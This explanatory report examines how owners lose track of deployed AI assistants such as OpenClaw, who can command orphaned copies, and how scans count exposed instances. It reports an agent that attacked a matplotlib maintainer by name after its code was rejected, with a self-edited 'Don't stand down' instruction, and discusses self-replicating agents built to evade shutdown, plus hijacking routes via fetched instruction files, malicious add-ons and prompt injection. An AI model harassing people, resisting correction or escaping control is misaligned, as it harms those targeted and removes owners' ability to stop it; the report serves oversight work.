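# Keeping track of deployed AI assistants: how copies on users' computers are found, checked and shut down

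## What a fleet of AI assistants is and how owners lose track of it

AI assistants, also called AI agents, are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. They answer mail, keep calendars, write files and run commands, often with nobody watching each step. Many run as separate copies on computers that don't belong to the model's developer (the organisation that trained it). Each running copy is called an instance and has its own settings, memory, tools and permissions. An instance's owner is whoever set it up and has the right to change or stop it. A fleet is all the instances that one owner has set up or that run on one product.

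Companies have kept inventories of laptops and software licences for decades. AI assistants are harder to track, largely because each has several parts, which sit in different places, belong to different people and can outlast one another. Unlike a forgotten licence, which does nothing, a forgotten assistant keeps reading mail if its machine still has power. An orphaned instance is one that still runs or still holds passwords but has no owner attending to it.

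### The parts of an instance

The model does the reading, reasoning and writing. It is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and on its own it only turns text into more text. The runtime, which some writers call a harness, is the software around the model. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, it connects the model to files, accounts and tools, and determines which actions the agent can take. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the instance use other services. Memory is whatever carries over from one conversation to the next. The host is the computer that runs the runtime.

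*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists tools, lasting memory and access to the operating system as what distinguishes these assistants from ordinary chatbots. The runtime and the host provide all three, so an assistant keeps its name, its notes and its access to the mailbox even if its owner switches to another company's model.

OpenClaw, a free assistant that people install on their own machines, is made of simple parts. According to its manual page *Agent workspace*, one folder holds text files with the operating instructions, a persona, notes about the user, long-term memory and daily logs. Another folder holds the configuration, credentials and records of past sessions. To move the assistant to a new machine, the owner copies the first folder there, points the configuration at it and starts the runtime. An owner who deletes only the first folder leaves the credentials on the disk.

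Copying makes assistants harder to count. Suppose an owner copies an assistant's folder to a second computer, starts it there and forgets to switch off the first one. Two instances now run with the same name, the same instructions and the same memories up to the day of the move, but a list that records assistants by name has one entry for both. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of many agents, deals with this by separating an agent's lasting identity from the running instance, so that the agent can restart or move without losing its authority or its audit trail. Counting running copies is better for finding or stopping assistants, because the running copies are what carry out actions such as sending email.

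### Where the parts can sit

In the oldest arrangement, everything runs on the provider's servers, and the user's computer holds only a browser or an app. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist quoted in IBM's *OpenClaw*, describes this as vertical integration, in which one provider tightly controls the model, the memory, the tools, the interface and the security. The provider, at least, can't easily lose track of assistants here, because every instance runs on the provider's own machines under a customer's account.

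When an assistant combines a local runtime with a hosted model, the runtime, the memory and the credentials sit on the user's computer. Whenever the assistant needs the model, the runtime sends text over the internet to the model's provider, under an account. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* describes this division for its own software. Sessions, memory files and settings stay on the host, the model provider receives the messages sent to the model, and chat platforms such as Slack or WhatsApp keep message data on their servers. The provider therefore sees requests from an account but may not know how many computers are using it. The provider can close the account, which cuts off access to the model but leaves the runtime, the memory and every other credential in place.

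A fully local instance runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on the user's own hardware. No model provider sees the prompts or can refuse to answer them, and nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. Hardware prices limit how many people can do this well. OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or an equivalent set of graphics processors, at roughly $30,000 or more, and warns that a single 24-gigabyte graphics card handles only lighter work and responds slowly. It also notes that local models skip the safety filters that providers run on their side. Even a fully local assistant usually relies on an outside company's chat service to exchange messages with its owner.

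An installation can use both hosted and local models. The same page of the manual gives settings for an assistant that uses a hosted model first and falls back to a local one if the hosted model fails, or the other way round, and it advises owners to keep hosted models configured even when they run a model locally. If an administrator records such an installation as "hosted" and then closes the account, the assistant may keep running on the local model.

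### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025, and it spread very fast in late January 2026. Its name changed from Clawdbot to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw on 30 January. A non-profit foundation now looks after it. People run it on Mac, Windows or Linux machines, connect it to a hosted or local model, and give it instructions through the chat apps they already use.

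According to OpenClaw's site, there is no hosted version, and by default an installation sends the foundation nothing except a daily check for new versions, which the user can turn off. This is good for privacy, but it also means the foundation has no customer list showing where the copies are. At most, it could see a daily signal from installations whose users left the check on.

*OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's report for the security firm Bitsight, mentions copies running on old laptops in basements, Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers), Mac minis bought for the purpose, and servers that anyone can rent for about $5. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes users who leave a Mac mini on around the clock. In about two weeks, Cruz found more than 30,000 copies that anyone on the internet could reach. That count leaves out copies whose owners had not opened them to the internet.

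Underhill (2026) points out in *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* that the changes of name made it harder for organisations to track the software and keep an inventory of it. An administrator who searched company machines for "Clawdbot" in February would have missed any copies staff had installed that week under a newer name. Cruz expected installations under both earlier names to decline once OpenClaw existed, but found that people were still setting up new copies of Moltbot, for reasons he could not identify. These copies matter because the versions before OpenClaw could run without a password.

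### How owners lose track

Companies probably lose track of an assistant most often when the person who set it up leaves. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent, which ends its active session, from deprovisioning it, which permanently removes its identity and all its permissions. An agent that has only been revoked may keep its registration and its trusted status with other systems. The paper proposes treating a company's agents as non-human employees, with a formal exit process that removes an agent's identifier from every access list and transfers or closes whatever it owned. That seems right for agents the company formally adopted, but it does little about an assistant that someone in accounts installed on a desktop computer under a personal login, because the company has no record that would start the exit process.

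Owners also die, and organisations dissolve. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) discusses this case for agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter or switch off. The paper is speculative and centres on a fictional technical standard dated 2035. An assistant on an office computer is far easier to stop than the agents it describes, because sooner or later the power fails or the rent goes unpaid. But the paper's observation about responsibility applies to office assistants too. Logging, oversight, incident response and liability all rely on a human owner, and none of them works as intended once that person is gone.

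Rented servers are easy to forget because starting one takes so little effort. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a research group's tool that creates an agent on a rented cloud machine with a single command. Nobody has to run the matching command to remove the agent when the project ends. An accountant can take a long time to question a small monthly charge on a company card, but the charge does leave a record, which an old laptop in the basement does not.

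An instance can also start others. In OpenClaw these are usually sub-agents, background runs that the main assistant launches for a task. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes fairly tight limits on them. By default a sub-agent cannot start its own sub-agents, one session can have at most five active at a time, and a stop command to the main assistant stops everything beneath it. An owner can allow a second level, which raises the maximum under one main session to 5 + (5 × 5) = 30 active sub-agents, though by default only eight can run at once. A run has no time limit unless the owner or the assistant sets one.

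Full copies are a bigger worry than sub-agents. In a testimonial that OpenClaw chose for its front page, a user says that he wanted to clone his assistant, that it worked out how to do so, and that three instances now run side by side in his chat server. He clearly knew about all three, but an assistant that can run commands on its host can in principle install software elsewhere. If it installs a separate copy of itself, the limits on sub-agents do not apply to that copy, and stopping the original does not stop it.

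An owner can also lose track of an instance by selling the computer it runs on. OpenClaw keeps its credentials, settings and transcripts on the host's disk, so a seller who does not wipe the disk hands them over with the machine. If the buyer starts the runtime again, knowingly or not, the assistant may still be able to reach the seller's mailbox and run up charges on the seller's model account.

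Owners can also lose track of assistants when a supplier closes. A small firm might install assistants in dental practices and then go bankrupt. Assistants that ran entirely on the firm's servers stop when the servers do, but those with runtimes on the practices' own computers can keep working as long as their model and accounts do. They would get no updates and might hold keys that only the firm knew about. A receptionist has no reason to ask who maintains an assistant that still books appointments.

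### Three things an owner can lose

In these stories, an owner may no longer know that an instance exists, may no longer know what it does, or may be unable to stop it. Any one of these problems can occur without the others.

A good register lists the agents that exist. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each entry include a unique identifier, the owner, the operator (whoever runs the agent day to day), the creation time, the tools the agent may use, its model and runtime, its memory stores, whether it may create sub-agents, and which actions need a person's approval. The paper also describes how an entry can become outdated without any new code being released, as when an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email or payments. The register still correctly lists the agent, but the entry no longer shows everything the agent can do.

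An assistant's instructions can also change after it is deployed. In the experiments for *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers let OpenClaw agents change any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. An owner who allows this cannot rely on the original instructions to predict what the assistant will do.

Willison (2026) describes a case outside the laboratory. A GitHub account that appeared to belong to an OpenClaw agent offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer turned it down, the account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. Willison thought the agent had done this on its own initiative. If he was right, an owner who checked only that the program was running would have seen nothing wrong.

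An owner may have an instance on the register and read every message it sends, but be unable to stop it because they lack the password to the machine it runs on. Conversely, closing a shared model account may halt instances that nobody had listed. Homeland Security News Wire argues that a convincing order to stop is of little use if the AI can still use its tools. It recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. The drill tests the agents as a team as well as one at a time.

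### An invented fleet

Suppose a company has put 1,000 assistants on its customers' computers, ten at each of 100 sites. Of these, 700 call a hosted model and 300 run an open-weight model on the customer's hardware. Each assistant sends a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is running, to the company's server at fixed intervals.

Someone scanning the internet could find 800 of the 1,000 assistants. The other 200 accept no connections from outside, although they can still connect out to send a heartbeat or call a model. A firewall usually covers a whole office, so these 200 may well be all the machines at 20 sites rather than two machines at each of the 100 sites. If hosted and open-weight models are as common among them as in the rest of the fleet, 140 call a hosted model and 60 run open weights, but the actual split could be different.

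The company has been careless in leaving 800 assistants visible to outsiders. As Underhill notes, OpenClaw is designed to accept connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation recommends a protected tunnel for access from elsewhere. A more careful company would have fewer assistants open to attack, and an outsider would find its assistants harder to count.

Then the company merges with another, and a new administrator inherits the reporting server and a list of installations that nobody has kept up to date. The list may include assistants that customers removed long ago and omit ones that a technician added last spring. The server shows which instances have reported and when, but an instance whose heartbeat somebody switched off looks the same as one that no longer exists. The computers belong to the customers, and the administrator does not know that the total is 1,000.

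## Who can command an assistant once its owner is gone

The administrator who inherited the hypothetical fleet has the right to give its 1,000 assistants orders, but the assistants cannot verify this. A runtime acts on messages from the chat account named in its settings, whoever is typing, and anyone with the password can open a mailbox. In practice, whoever holds the accounts and other resources an assistant depends on controls it. After the owner dies or goes bankrupt, that person may have no right to control the assistant.

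An ordinary assistant such as OpenClaw depends on seven things, often in different hands.

| Dependency | Who holds it | What the holder can make the instance do |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | The provider, any reseller in between, and anyone with the account key; for a local model, anyone who can change the files | A provider or reseller supplies the text that the runtime turns into actions, so it could in principle trigger anything the instance has permission to do. Someone with only the key can run up charges but cannot steer the instance |
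| Credentials for mail, files and other services | The owner, the services that issued them, and anyone with a copy | Nothing directly, but someone with a copy can act in the instance's name, and a service can narrow what the instance may do |
| Software updates | The publisher of the runtime and the site that distributes it | Almost anything, once the instance installs the new version |
| Add-on skills and fetched instruction files | The add-on's author, the marketplace, and whoever controls the web address | Follow new instructions or run new scripts, within its permissions |
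| The chat account it takes orders from | The account's user, the chat company, and anyone who later gets the login or phone number | Whatever the owner could ask for in a chat |
| The hosting account | Whoever has the login for the rented server, and the hosting company | Almost anything, because the holder can edit the disk, restart the server or copy it |
| The computer itself | Whoever has the machine or can log in as its administrator | Almost anything, including handing over its stored passwords |

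Someone who takes over the computer usually gains most other forms of access too, because OpenClaw keeps its credentials, settings and instructions on the disk. Copying one mail password gives access to only one mailbox. Many people with such access can also stop the instance, for example by closing an account or cutting the power.

Control of an assistant can pass to a stranger without anyone intending it. Phone companies give lapsed numbers to new customers. If an assistant takes orders from one of those numbers through a chat app, the new customer may be able to open a chat account with that number and send messages that look like the old owner's.

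The hypothetical administrator's reporting server gives no control over the assistants unless it also sends them instructions or updates. The old company's domain name, model account and technicians' logins would be more useful for controlling them, and the people drawing up the merger could easily overlook these assets.

### Instructions fetched from a website

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew a lot of attention in late January 2026. To join, an owner sent an assistant the link to a skill, an add-on that consists of written instructions and sometimes scripts. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, quotes the part of the skill that created a lasting dependency. If four hours or more had passed since its last visit, the assistant was to fetch a file from moltbook.com and follow it. (OpenClaw's name for this scheduled waking is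 a heartbeat, but it is a different thing from the status messages that the invented fleet sends.)

The site's owner could change that file at any time, and each assistant would automatically pick up the new version on its next visit. Willison remarked that users had to hope the owner never betrayed them and nobody broke into the site. Neither he nor the security firm Wiz, which examined the site a day later, reports that the owner misused the power to change the file.

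Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a key in Moltbook's public code that let anyone read and change the whole database, because nobody had switched on the rules that limit what such a key can do. The researchers could read the login token of every registered agent and edit any post, which they confirmed by changing one. They contacted the maintainer on the evening of 31 January, and he closed the last hole a little over three hours later.

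A stolen token let a stranger post on Moltbook as somebody else's agent, but it did not give access to the computer that the agent ran on. Editing posts was probably more dangerous, because thousands of assistants read them and a model can mistake an attacker's text for an instruction (prompt injection). Wiz's edit was a harmless test message, so nobody knows how many assistants would have followed a malicious instruction. The database also held private messages in which agents had shared keys for OpenAI accounts in plain text, and a stranger could have tried those keys outside Moltbook.

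Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of about 88 agents each. The registration count is a poor measure of how many assistants were running, because anyone could register as many agents as they liked with a short program, and the site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. A few owners may also have had far more accounts than the average.

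If a site like this closes, a stranger can gain control of the file by buying the domain name. People rent domain names, usually a year at a time. When the owner dies or the company's card stops working, the renewal fails, and after a waiting period the name goes back on sale. The new owner can then put a different file at the old address. They can also get an ordinary security certificate for the site, because issuers only check who controls the name now. On its next visit, the assistant fetches the new file over an encrypted connection, with no warning. The new owner also receives mail sent to addresses at the domain, including password-reset links for the previous owner's other accounts.

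Nobody seems to have documented this happening to an AI assistant, but something similar happened to OpenClaw's old accounts. When the project dropped the name Clawdbot, scammers took over its abandoned GitHub and X accounts, according to *When OpenClaw, Your AI Personal Assistant, Becomes the Backdoor* (Simonovich, 2026). They launched a fake cryptocurrency that reached a market value of $16 million before collapsing. The scammers were after money, but an assistant still set to download files from the old GitHub account could have downloaded files from them.

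Suppose each assistant in the invented fleet fetches its instructions from the company's domain every four hours. The merged company forgets to renew the domain, and a stranger registers it and puts a new instruction file there. If all 1,000 assistants are switched on and their visits are evenly spread, 250 fetch the stranger's file in the first hour and all of them have it within four hours. The 200 hidden from scanners fetch it too, because they make the connection themselves.

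### Add-ons that change hands

An add-on's author can sell it, give it away or lose the password to the account that publishes it. Whoever takes over can then release a new version under the same name. Assistants that install the update run its instructions or scripts with the permissions they already had. An orphaned instance that never updates its add-ons keeps the old version, which gives it some protection unless the add-on fetches part of its instructions from the web each time it runs, as Moltbook's did.

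Reported cases of an OpenClaw add-on turning hostile after a sale are hard to find, but there are plenty of hostile add-ons. The news site VentureBeat reports that the security firm Koi found 341 on ClawHub, OpenClaw's add-on marketplace, and that the count had reached 824 by mid-February. McKerchar, in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, adds that criminals were already discussing how to use add-ons to support botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one command.

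Metere (2026) says in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* that OpenClaw installs plug-ins without enforcing a check of the author's digital signature. Metere promotes a rival version of the software, but OpenClaw's code is public, so others can check the claim. Enforcing signatures would stop a thief who took over the publishing account without the author's signing key, but not a buyer who got the key as part of the sale.

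How much someone gains by acquiring an add-on, or skill, depends on what it could already access. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* reports more than 127 skills that request private keys or passwords, including some that request the master password to a password manager. Someone who acquires one of these skills could collect those credentials from every user who installs the next version.

### Open control pages and sold access

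OpenClaw has a control page that the owner opens in a browser to manage the assistant and store its keys. If the page is reachable from the internet and has no password, a stranger who finds it can use it as the owner would. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that the security firm SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 copies as open to attackers running commands on them. An intruder who gains full control can use everything the assistant can, including logins to other computers, open browser sessions and messaging accounts. The intruder's actions can look normal because the assistant already had permission for them.

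SecurityScorecard blamed a default setting that opens the control page to every network the computer is on. Underhill says instead that the software accepts only local connections by default. The software was changing quickly, so they may have looked at different versions.

A password does not always help either. Several versions of OpenClaw had a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, and security researchers disagree about how it worked. Simonovich describes a malicious web page that steals the token for the control page. The attack would then need somebody to open that malicious page in a browser, which is unlikely on a machine nobody uses. According to *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), anyone who could reach the assistant over the network could download its stored keys without logging in. That would work even on a computer nobody had touched for months. OpenClaw's developers have fixed the flaw, but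 as VentureBeat notes, administrators have to update each copy themselves, and an orphaned instance has nobody to do it.

Exposure does not prove that anyone has taken over a copy. Simonovich, citing Bitsight, lists more than 30,000 instances as "actively compromised", but Cruz's count for Bitsight was of copies that anyone could reach. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed copies to earlier breaches, but that does not show that anyone was controlling the assistants.

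Intruders can also sell what they find. On 22 February 2026, a user called "fluffyduck" advertised access to a computer belonging to the chief executive of a small automation company in the United Kingdom. The advertisement appeared on BreachForums, a site where criminals trade stolen data. For $25,000 in cryptocurrency, the buyer would get administrator access to the computer, the company's database and the executive's OpenClaw assistant with all its conversations. The buyer would also get the keys to a trading account and the token for the Telegram bot the executive used to talk to the assistant.

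Simonovich, who found the listing, argues that the assistant was its most valuable part. The executive had told the assistant about his family, his finances and his business, and OpenClaw had stored all of this in unencrypted text files. An intruder on an ordinary computer has to search for that kind of information.

A buyer could also have used the administrator access to rewrite the assistant's instructions, and the bot token to send the executive messages that appeared to come from his own assistant. According to the seller, the executive was chatting with the assistant while the seller wrote the advertisement. Even an attentive owner like him might not have noticed a second person giving it orders. With an orphaned instance, the buyer would get less fresh information but could probably keep control for longer.

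The evidence for the sale is weak because it comes from the seller, who had joined the forum that month and had no reputation on it. Neither Simonovich nor VentureBeat reports that anyone paid. Simonovich's employer, Cato Networks, sells products that block assistants like this one. The listing is still plausible, because an intruder with that level of access could read OpenClaw's files.

Unattended assistants may be fairly common in companies. Etay Maor, also of Cato, told VentureBeat that organisations are already trying out AI tools, losing interest and leaving agents running with their credentials intact, but he gave no numbers.

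### An agent whose owner nobody could find

An AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, after he turned down its code. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, one of several posts he wrote about it, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code, and that he had set this task aside to help beginners learn.

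At first nobody knew whose agent it was. In *Forensics and More Fallout*, a later post on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. To rule out impostors, he asked the real owner to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of an account, but not who had set the agent up or what instructions it had been given.

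According to GitHub's records, the agent was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack came about eight hours in. Shambaugh considered this good evidence that it was acting on its own. Long activity shows that a program was at work, but a person could still have given it the idea for the attack. The agent's own comments were no help, since it claimed both that an operator had instructed it and that it had deployed itself.

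The operator then came forward anonymously, as Shambaugh recounts in *The Operator Came Forward* (archived by the AI Incident Database, 2026). The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything it did. An investigator who went to one model provider would have found only part of the agent's activity. The operator described the project as a social experiment, and said that they mostly sent the agent replies of five to ten words and told it to answer comments without asking them. After the attack, they told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days.

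The agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when that line appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, so text from strangers may have helped shape it. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI. These seem like reasonable guesses, but nobody has verified the operator's story, and the only independent records cover the agent's activity on GitHub.

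Other people tried to take control in the meantime. Commenters on Shambaugh's blog said that strangers had filled the agent's GitHub pages with prompt injection attempts and text meant to make its model refuse to continue. Shambaugh controlled nothing the agent depended on, so he could only ask the operator to shut it down and GitHub to keep the account as a public record, after which the account went quiet.

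### Agents built to have no controlling owner

MJ Rathbun's operator could have stopped it at any time. Some people build agents that nobody, including themselves, can stop so easily. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that earns the money to run, can move or copy itself between computers, adapts when conditions change, and needs no person to keep it going.

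Trusted hardware can take control away from the person who sets the agent up. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a protected region of a processor, with memory that the operating system cannot read. The agent's program creates its secret keys inside this region and never releases them. If one of these keys controls a cryptocurrency wallet, only the program can spend the money in it. Outsiders can check that nobody has altered the program by using remote attestation, a signed statement from the chip about which software it has loaded.

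*Agent Inheritance Protocol* gives Spore.fun, launched in 2024, as a live example. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue cryptocurrency tokens to raise money, and create successor agents. Some have survived in the market and others have died out.

People build such agents mainly to make money. The agent trades or sells services, pays its own bills and passes the surplus to its builder. The builder often keeps a key that sets the agent's goals, in which case the agent becomes ownerless only when the builder dies or loses the key. Qu and colleagues also expect some people to release agents as open-ended experiments, in the spirit of early Bitcoin. Customers also have a reason to like agents whose keys are out of the builder's reach, because the builder cannot empty the agent's wallet.

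Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays for everything and can end the agent by stopping the program or withdrawing its credentials. At the second, the agent supports itself but still runs on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has. A third-level agent starts copies of itself elsewhere, and survives if new copies appear faster than others can remove them. If it starts five copies a week and hosts close four, it keeps spreading. This comparison overstates the agent's chances of survival if all the copies use one wallet or one model provider, because a single refusal would affect every copy at once. A fourth-level agent can also change its own code and methods when platforms try to block it.

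Reaching even the second level is difficult. Over any period, the agent's expected revenue, E[R], has to cover its costs:

E[R] ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Qu and colleagues mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Running that model for a full week would cost about $168, which would leave about $32 of the agent's earnings for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, so the comparison shows only how narrow the margin could be. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which agents completed 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Newer models probably do better, so that result is a poor guide to what agents can earn now.

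Builders who want a share of the profits may also keep some control. If all copies draw on a wallet shared with the builder, the builder can cut off their funds by emptying it. Qu and colleagues expect this arrangement, or one in which each copy pays the builder a kind of tax, to appear earlier than fully independent agents.

The strongest objection is that nobody can correct an agent like this. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes how the agent's model may change, its memory grows, and it may drift towards whatever earns money, including fraud, with no owner to answer for it. A builder can honestly promise customers never to interfere, but that promise also prevents the builder from repairing mistakes. That seems unwise for an agent that can spend money and contact strangers.

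Outsiders still have some power over an agent whose owner is gone. Whoever runs the computer can switch it off, even if trusted hardware keeps the agent's memory private. Companies that issue digital currencies can freeze the agent's funds, and websites and data services can refuse to serve it. These measures can stop the agent or limit what it does, but they do not let anyone give it better instructions.

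The fictional standard in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* would keep someone in charge by requiring every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a register records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If the heir does not, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if the vote fails, the agent passes to a shared commons. The paper also describes attacks on the standard. In one, thieves bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and then take the agents. In the last, an agent inherits itself by inventing a human heir, buying identity papers and hiring people to pass the checks.

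## Finding and counting assistants that are on no list

A scan of the internet can find a forgotten assistant that accepts connections from outside. In the invented fleet, 800 of the 1,000 assistants do. The new administrator can look for the other 200 in the reporting server's logs, in the model provider's bills, or at the customers' offices. The security companies that produced most of the published figures on OpenClaw have no such records, so their counts include only assistants that a scan can find.

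### How a scan recognises an assistant

A computer directly on the internet has a numerical address. Most scans cover the older address system, IPv4, which has about 4.3 billion addresses. At each address, programs can wait for connections on numbered channels called ports, and OpenClaw normally uses port 18789. The scanner tries that port at every address and requests a web page if something answers. Cruz scanned the whole internet this way every day, and each scan took only a few hours.

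An open port is weak evidence that a computer is running OpenClaw, since any program can use any port. The scanner therefore compares the computer's response with responses from known copies of OpenClaw, a technique called fingerprinting. The security firm Hunt.io tried several fingerprints in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* and got very different results.

| Clue | Why it works | Copies found |
|---|---|---|
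| Page title | The control page has the title "Clawdbot Control", "Moltbot Control" or "OpenClaw Control" | 17,590 |
| Response headers | The technical lines that come before the page follow the same pattern on every copy | 8,260 |
| Names of script files | The names change with each release, so they also reveal the version | 8,164 |
| Page length | The page is 667 to 671 bytes long, or 841, depending on the version | 7,619 |
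| Page content | Unmodified copies of one version have identical pages | 6,801 |
| Security certificate | Some copies use home-made certificates that name "Clawdbot" or "Moltbot" as the organisation | 189 |

All the searches except the first covered only ports 18789 and 18791. This probably explains most of the gap, because only 47.3% of the copies were on port 18789. Another 30.1% were on port 80 and 18.9% on port 443, the usual ports for websites. The certificate search was affected most, since encrypted pages are normally on port 443.

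Fingerprints also go out of date. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, a company that runs a search engine for internet-connected machines, reports 21,639 copies on 31 January 2026. Censys searched for the two older page titles but not for "OpenClaw Control", although the project had taken its new name the day before. In Hunt.io's data, published on 3 February, 8.8% of copies had the new title. At that rate Censys would have missed about 2,100 copies, though it probably missed fewer because it searched so soon after the change. The same search a month later could have missed most new installations.

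Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw are successive names for the same software, but Hunt.io mistook them for competing versions. It suggested that Clawdbot, the oldest name, might be the best maintained because it accounted for 68.9% of the copies. More likely, most owners had not updated their copies in the week since the project dropped that name.

The owner's choices during setup determine whether a scanner can reach a copy. According to Cruz, the owner can set OpenClaw to accept connections from its own computer only, from every network, or through a private network. Someone who rents a server and wants to reach the assistant from a phone will be tempted to allow every network. Others keep the local setting but put a web server in front of the assistant that forwards outside connections, which OpenClaw then treats as local. More cautious owners use an encrypted tunnel, which keeps the assistant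 out of scans. Censys knew of no reliable figure for how many do.

Scans find mostly rented servers. When Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of its addresses, 98.6% belonged to hosting and cloud companies. A Mac mini behind a home router would hardly ever appear, because the router normally blocks incoming connections. So scans are worst at finding old laptops and office desktops, which are also among the easiest machines to forget.

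A hidden assistant still makes outgoing connections, and the websites it visits may be able to recognise it. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes a decoy website for studying this. Each AI agent or human volunteer gets a private copy of the site at an address containing ten random characters, so the researchers know who produced which traffic. A script on the page records the visitor's browser characteristics and actions. This method could detect assistants behind a firewall, but each website would detect only those that visit it, and an assistant that only answers mail might never visit a website.

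### Why the OpenClaw counts differ

The security-rating firm SecurityScorecard published its first count of exposed OpenClaw instances on 9 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses. SecurityScorecard's own page, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, says the firm found more than 40,000 in its first 24 hours of scanning. Constantinescu (2026) reports in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the number had passed 135,000 by 12 February.

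Two counts from late March used Censys's search engine. Etay Maor of Cato Networks looked up the number during his interview with VentureBeat, which Claw Times reposted, and got "almost half a million". The security site CyberDesserts ran its own search and got 63,070, as it explains in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*, a later notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, gives only a wide range.

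| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Pages with either of the two older titles |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 17,470 | Pages with any of the three titles, on any port |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | All distinct copies seen over 13 days, on port 18789 only |
| 9 February | Infosecurity Magazine, for SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances, at 28,663 addresses |
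| 12 February | Constantinescu, for SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Instances reachable from the internet |
| Late March | Claw Times, for Maor | Almost 500,000 | A live search whose exact terms Maor did not give |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Copies that Censys labels as OpenClaw, on four ports |
| After 23 April | ThaiCERT | 65,000 to 180,000 | Servers reachable from the internet |

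Some of these numbers are totals for a period and others are for a single date. A copy tried out on 28 January and deleted the next day is included in Cruz's 30,000, but would not be in a count for 8 February. The totals also depend on what is counted. SecurityScorecard found about 1.4 instances per address, so it could have reported either 40,000 instances or 29,000 addresses. Hunt.io's search returns a separate result for each combination of address, port and hostname, so one assistant answering on two ports may appear twice.

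The jump from 40,214 to 135,000 is harder to explain. SecurityScorecard attributes it to people adopting the software, which was certainly happening, but a new scan also finds more copies as it has time to cover more of the internet. The general-purpose scanner at Cruz's company, which checks hundreds of ports and takes a long time to cover the internet, recorded only about 350 copies on 27 January, although it had found almost 1,000 since the start of the year. Cruz warns that more than 350 were online that day and that the scanner caught only some of them. Constantinescu describes SecurityScorecard's 135,000 as a sharp rise on counts that had come out the same day, so new installations alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

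The two late-March figures differ by a factor of almost eight, although they come from the same search engine within days of each other. CyberDesserts published its search terms, so anyone with access can repeat the search. Maor's figure has no published search terms behind it, and could easily have come from a looser search, such as one that includes old records or other programs on the same port. *ASTELD* (2026), an academic paper on classifying AI agents, repeats the half-million figure without adding a new measurement.

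The 63,070 is probably too low. CyberDesserts searched only OpenClaw's default port and three neighbouring ones, and nearly all its results (63,005) were on the default port. Hunt.io had found about half of all copies on the two website ports. If the default port still had 47.3% of copies in March, the full count would be about 133,000 (63,005 / 0.473), almost the same as SecurityScorecard's February figure, and the 53% fall that CyberDesserts reports would disappear. This calculation is rough, because owners may have changed which ports they use and some copies answer on several, but it is enough to put the fall in doubt. CyberDesserts also notes that an assistant drops out of the count when its owner closes the port, even if it keeps running.

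At most, these counts support an estimate of tens of thousands of copies reachable at any one time in early 2026, and perhaps more than 100,000. Nobody has a good figure for all running copies. Maps can also be unreliable. Cruz found that a widely shared map of OpenClaw installations actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

### A year of daily scans

Researchers have a much longer record for Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models on the user's own computer. An assistant can use Ollama to run its model locally, but an Ollama server is not itself an assistant and doesn't belong in a count of them. The record is useful here because it shows how quickly machines appear and disappear.

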